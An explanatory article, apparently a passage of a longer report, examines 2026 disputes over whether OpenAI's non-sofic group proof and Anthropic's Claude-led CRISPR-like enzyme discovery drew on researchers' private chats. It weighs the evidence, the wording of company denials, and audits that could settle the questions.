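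In algebra, a group is a collection of things, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined according to certain rules. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For decades nobody knew of a group that was not sofic. On 31 July 2026 an OpenAI paper began to circulate with a construction of such a group and solutions to nine other problems.

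In a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026), Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, writes that work by his collaborator Gábor Kun, and papers the two had written together, played a decisive role in the proof's crucial step, Proposition 2.3. He was pleased to see this, but he and a colleague in Dresden had also been discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT over the preceding months.

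Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether those chats had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". According to Thom, Sellke's full answer to this question was: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom published the exchange on Mastodon in September, after OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes his posts at length.

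#### Could the chats have been in the training data?

Thom turned off training on his chats on 29 June, 32 days before the proof began to circulate. OpenAI's rules excluded his later chats from training, but not necessarily his earlier ones.

OpenAI could have used those earlier chats only if they took place before it stopped collecting data for the model that found the proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) identifies that model as Astra. The training summary for GPT-6 Astra gives 6 August as the date of its latest data, but it describes the version released in September. An earlier version had produced a proof by 31 July, so its data must have ended before then, possibly before some or all of the chats. The summary therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI could have used the chats.

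A model could also have used the chats without being trained on them, if the system that found the proof could retrieve them. Thom asked about that too, and Sellke clearly denied it. Thom's quoted posts don't contradict this part of the denial.

#### What does the choice of route show?

Thom became suspicious because the model took his approach with Kun, which he called "not the main line of attack". He considered other approaches more promising, including one based on quantum games, and wondered why the model had such a detailed command of his.

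How much this should count depends on how likely the model was to take the same route without the chats. Suppose that, before seeing the proof, we give a 10% chance that the chats helped. Suppose also that, among models that succeed, 60% of those with such help would use Thom's approach and 20% of those without it. Seeing the approach in the proof would raise our estimate to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

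These figures are invented, and the 20% could be far too low. If the quantum approach cannot yet produce a proof, every model that succeeds will have used a different approach. In the extreme case where only Thom and Kun's approach works, both percentages are 100% and the estimate stays at 10%. Experts judge an approach by how promising it looks in advance, but a model that can try many approaches will report the one that worked, which will sometimes be one that specialists had neglected.

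The published papers also account for much of what the model knew. One of the theories involved, centralizer rigidity, had been in a public preprint since January 2019. OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on Thom and Kun's earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge.

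Thom's guest post gives further evidence that the chats were not the main source. He had always hoped that centralizer rigidity would have significant applications, but he had not found a setting where it could be used as effectively as in the one the model found. His chats are therefore unlikely to have contained the central idea of the construction, though they could have contained useful smaller steps, or corrections that taught the model to handle the theory properly.

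Thom could look for such steps himself. A step that appears in both the proof and his chats, but in no published paper, would be much stronger evidence than the choice of approach. He would have to check whether he or ChatGPT wrote it first, because if ChatGPT had suggested it, a later model might have produced it again without the chat.

An experiment would have to use a model from before August. Thom explained the proof's main ideas on the website MathOverflow within days of its appearance, so the training data of any model trained on later web data may include his explanation.

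#### Thom's objection to the denial

Thom had asked separately about training and about access during the work. OpenAI made the same distinction in its Navier–Stokes statement, and conceded that it could not rule out that training on de-identified data had contributed. Thom concluded that Sellke's reply must have addressed only direct access, and called it dishonest and "unjustifiably broad and materially misleading". He also complained that the reply did not mention his privacy setting or any check of his account.

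Thom is right that the reply was broader than its stated support justified. Read naturally, "that did not happen" denies both possibilities. To justify denying training, OpenAI would have needed to search the data for his chats or give a reason they could not be there, such as an early cutoff or a decision not to use consumer chats for that model. OpenAI may have had such a reason, but Sellke did not give one in the reply.

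The charge of dishonesty is harder to support. Sellke may have thought he was being asked whether the model had looked at the chats, and answered that question truthfully. The later statement about Navier–Stokes does not show that his denial was false, because it concerned a different model, different users and possibly different settings, but it does show that OpenAI knew it could not always answer such a question with an unqualified no.

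Notebookcheck notes that Thom has not claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his chats. He wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial, arguing that only OpenAI has the data that could establish what happened. InternetUA reports that he also objects more broadly that a company could, without users' consent, improve its models with their unpublished research and then compete with them to publish first. OpenAI did not promptly comment to The Verge for its report *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work*, and had not publicly addressed Thom's posts by 10 September.

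### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling it. The company said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, which is equivalent to more than two years of continuous work by a single agent. In a CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) describes the discovery as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

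A team at the University of Copenhagen had been working on something very similar to Anthropic's discovery and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested.

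When asked about the chats in September, Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times.

The resemblance is weaker evidence of copying than a similar resemblance between two mathematical proofs would be. A proof can take many forms, so two proofs that share an odd intermediate step probably have a common source. The DNA pattern was already in the databases, and two competent searches of the same data can find it independently. Shared details that the data did not require would be stronger evidence, such as the same obscure gene as a starting point, the same arbitrary threshold for a match, or the same mistake in labelling a protein.

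Training could explain the discovery only if the Copenhagen team shared its work before Anthropic stopped collecting data for the model that ran the search, and if the team's settings allowed training. If Anthropic's denial is accurate, neither condition needs to be checked. The denial goes further than OpenAI's statement about Navier–Stokes because it denies any role for training.

Taken literally, though, the denial is too broad, since Anthropic does train on the chats of users who permit it. The company may have meant only the model used in the search, or only the Copenhagen team's transcripts. Either claim could be true. An auditor would check the first by looking at the list of the model's training sources, and the second by looking at the team's account settings and whether Anthropic's safety systems had flagged any of its chats.

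Mestre's explanation does not require training, because a person who already suspected where the system was could have pointed the agents towards a particular family of viruses or enzymes and left them to do the rest. That person might have had the idea independently, or picked it up from a paper, a talk or a colleague. Preventing the biology team from reading user transcripts blocks only one of the ways such an idea could reach them. The prompts and the agents' search logs would show when the search narrowed and whether a person had told the agents to narrow it.

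Anthropic could also repeat the search with the original prompts and databases, using an older model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen team shared its work. It could then remove any hints from the prompts and run the search again. If the model consistently failed over several attempts without the hints, that would support Mestre's reading. Each run would take about 20,000 agent-hours, much less than repeating the Navier–Stokes search.

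### Reactions from researchers

Axios described the central issue as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools for unpublished discoveries (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Сизов (2026) wrote in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* that within a week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, other mathematicians had begun to wonder whether their own use of Codex had gone into OpenAI's new models.

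Сизов also reports on an open letter signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often considered the highest honour in mathematics. They complained that companies often announce AI solutions too hastily to describe them properly, isolate the new ideas and cite earlier work. They said this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

A company could act on most of that complaint without knowing what its models had trained on. Mathematicians could compare a finished proof with the published literature and add the missing references. They could have done this for the First Proof solutions that borrowed an earlier paper's terminology without citing it. If a proof drew on a private chat, outsiders could not make that comparison unless the user came forward. Thom and Buckmaster could raise their questions only because they recognised the mathematics.

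Sizov expects the disputes to encourage secrecy, because a company that learns of a promising approach can now spend tens of millions of dollars to reach the proof before the people who thought of the approach. That reason for secrecy would remain even if every company stopped training on chats.

On 8 October the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, published statements on AI in mathematics by Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) in *KI in der Mathematik*. The center's summary of their views includes advice to researchers to consider data protection. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account would need to do this before the first chat about an unpublished idea, though no setting would have stopped the rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge.
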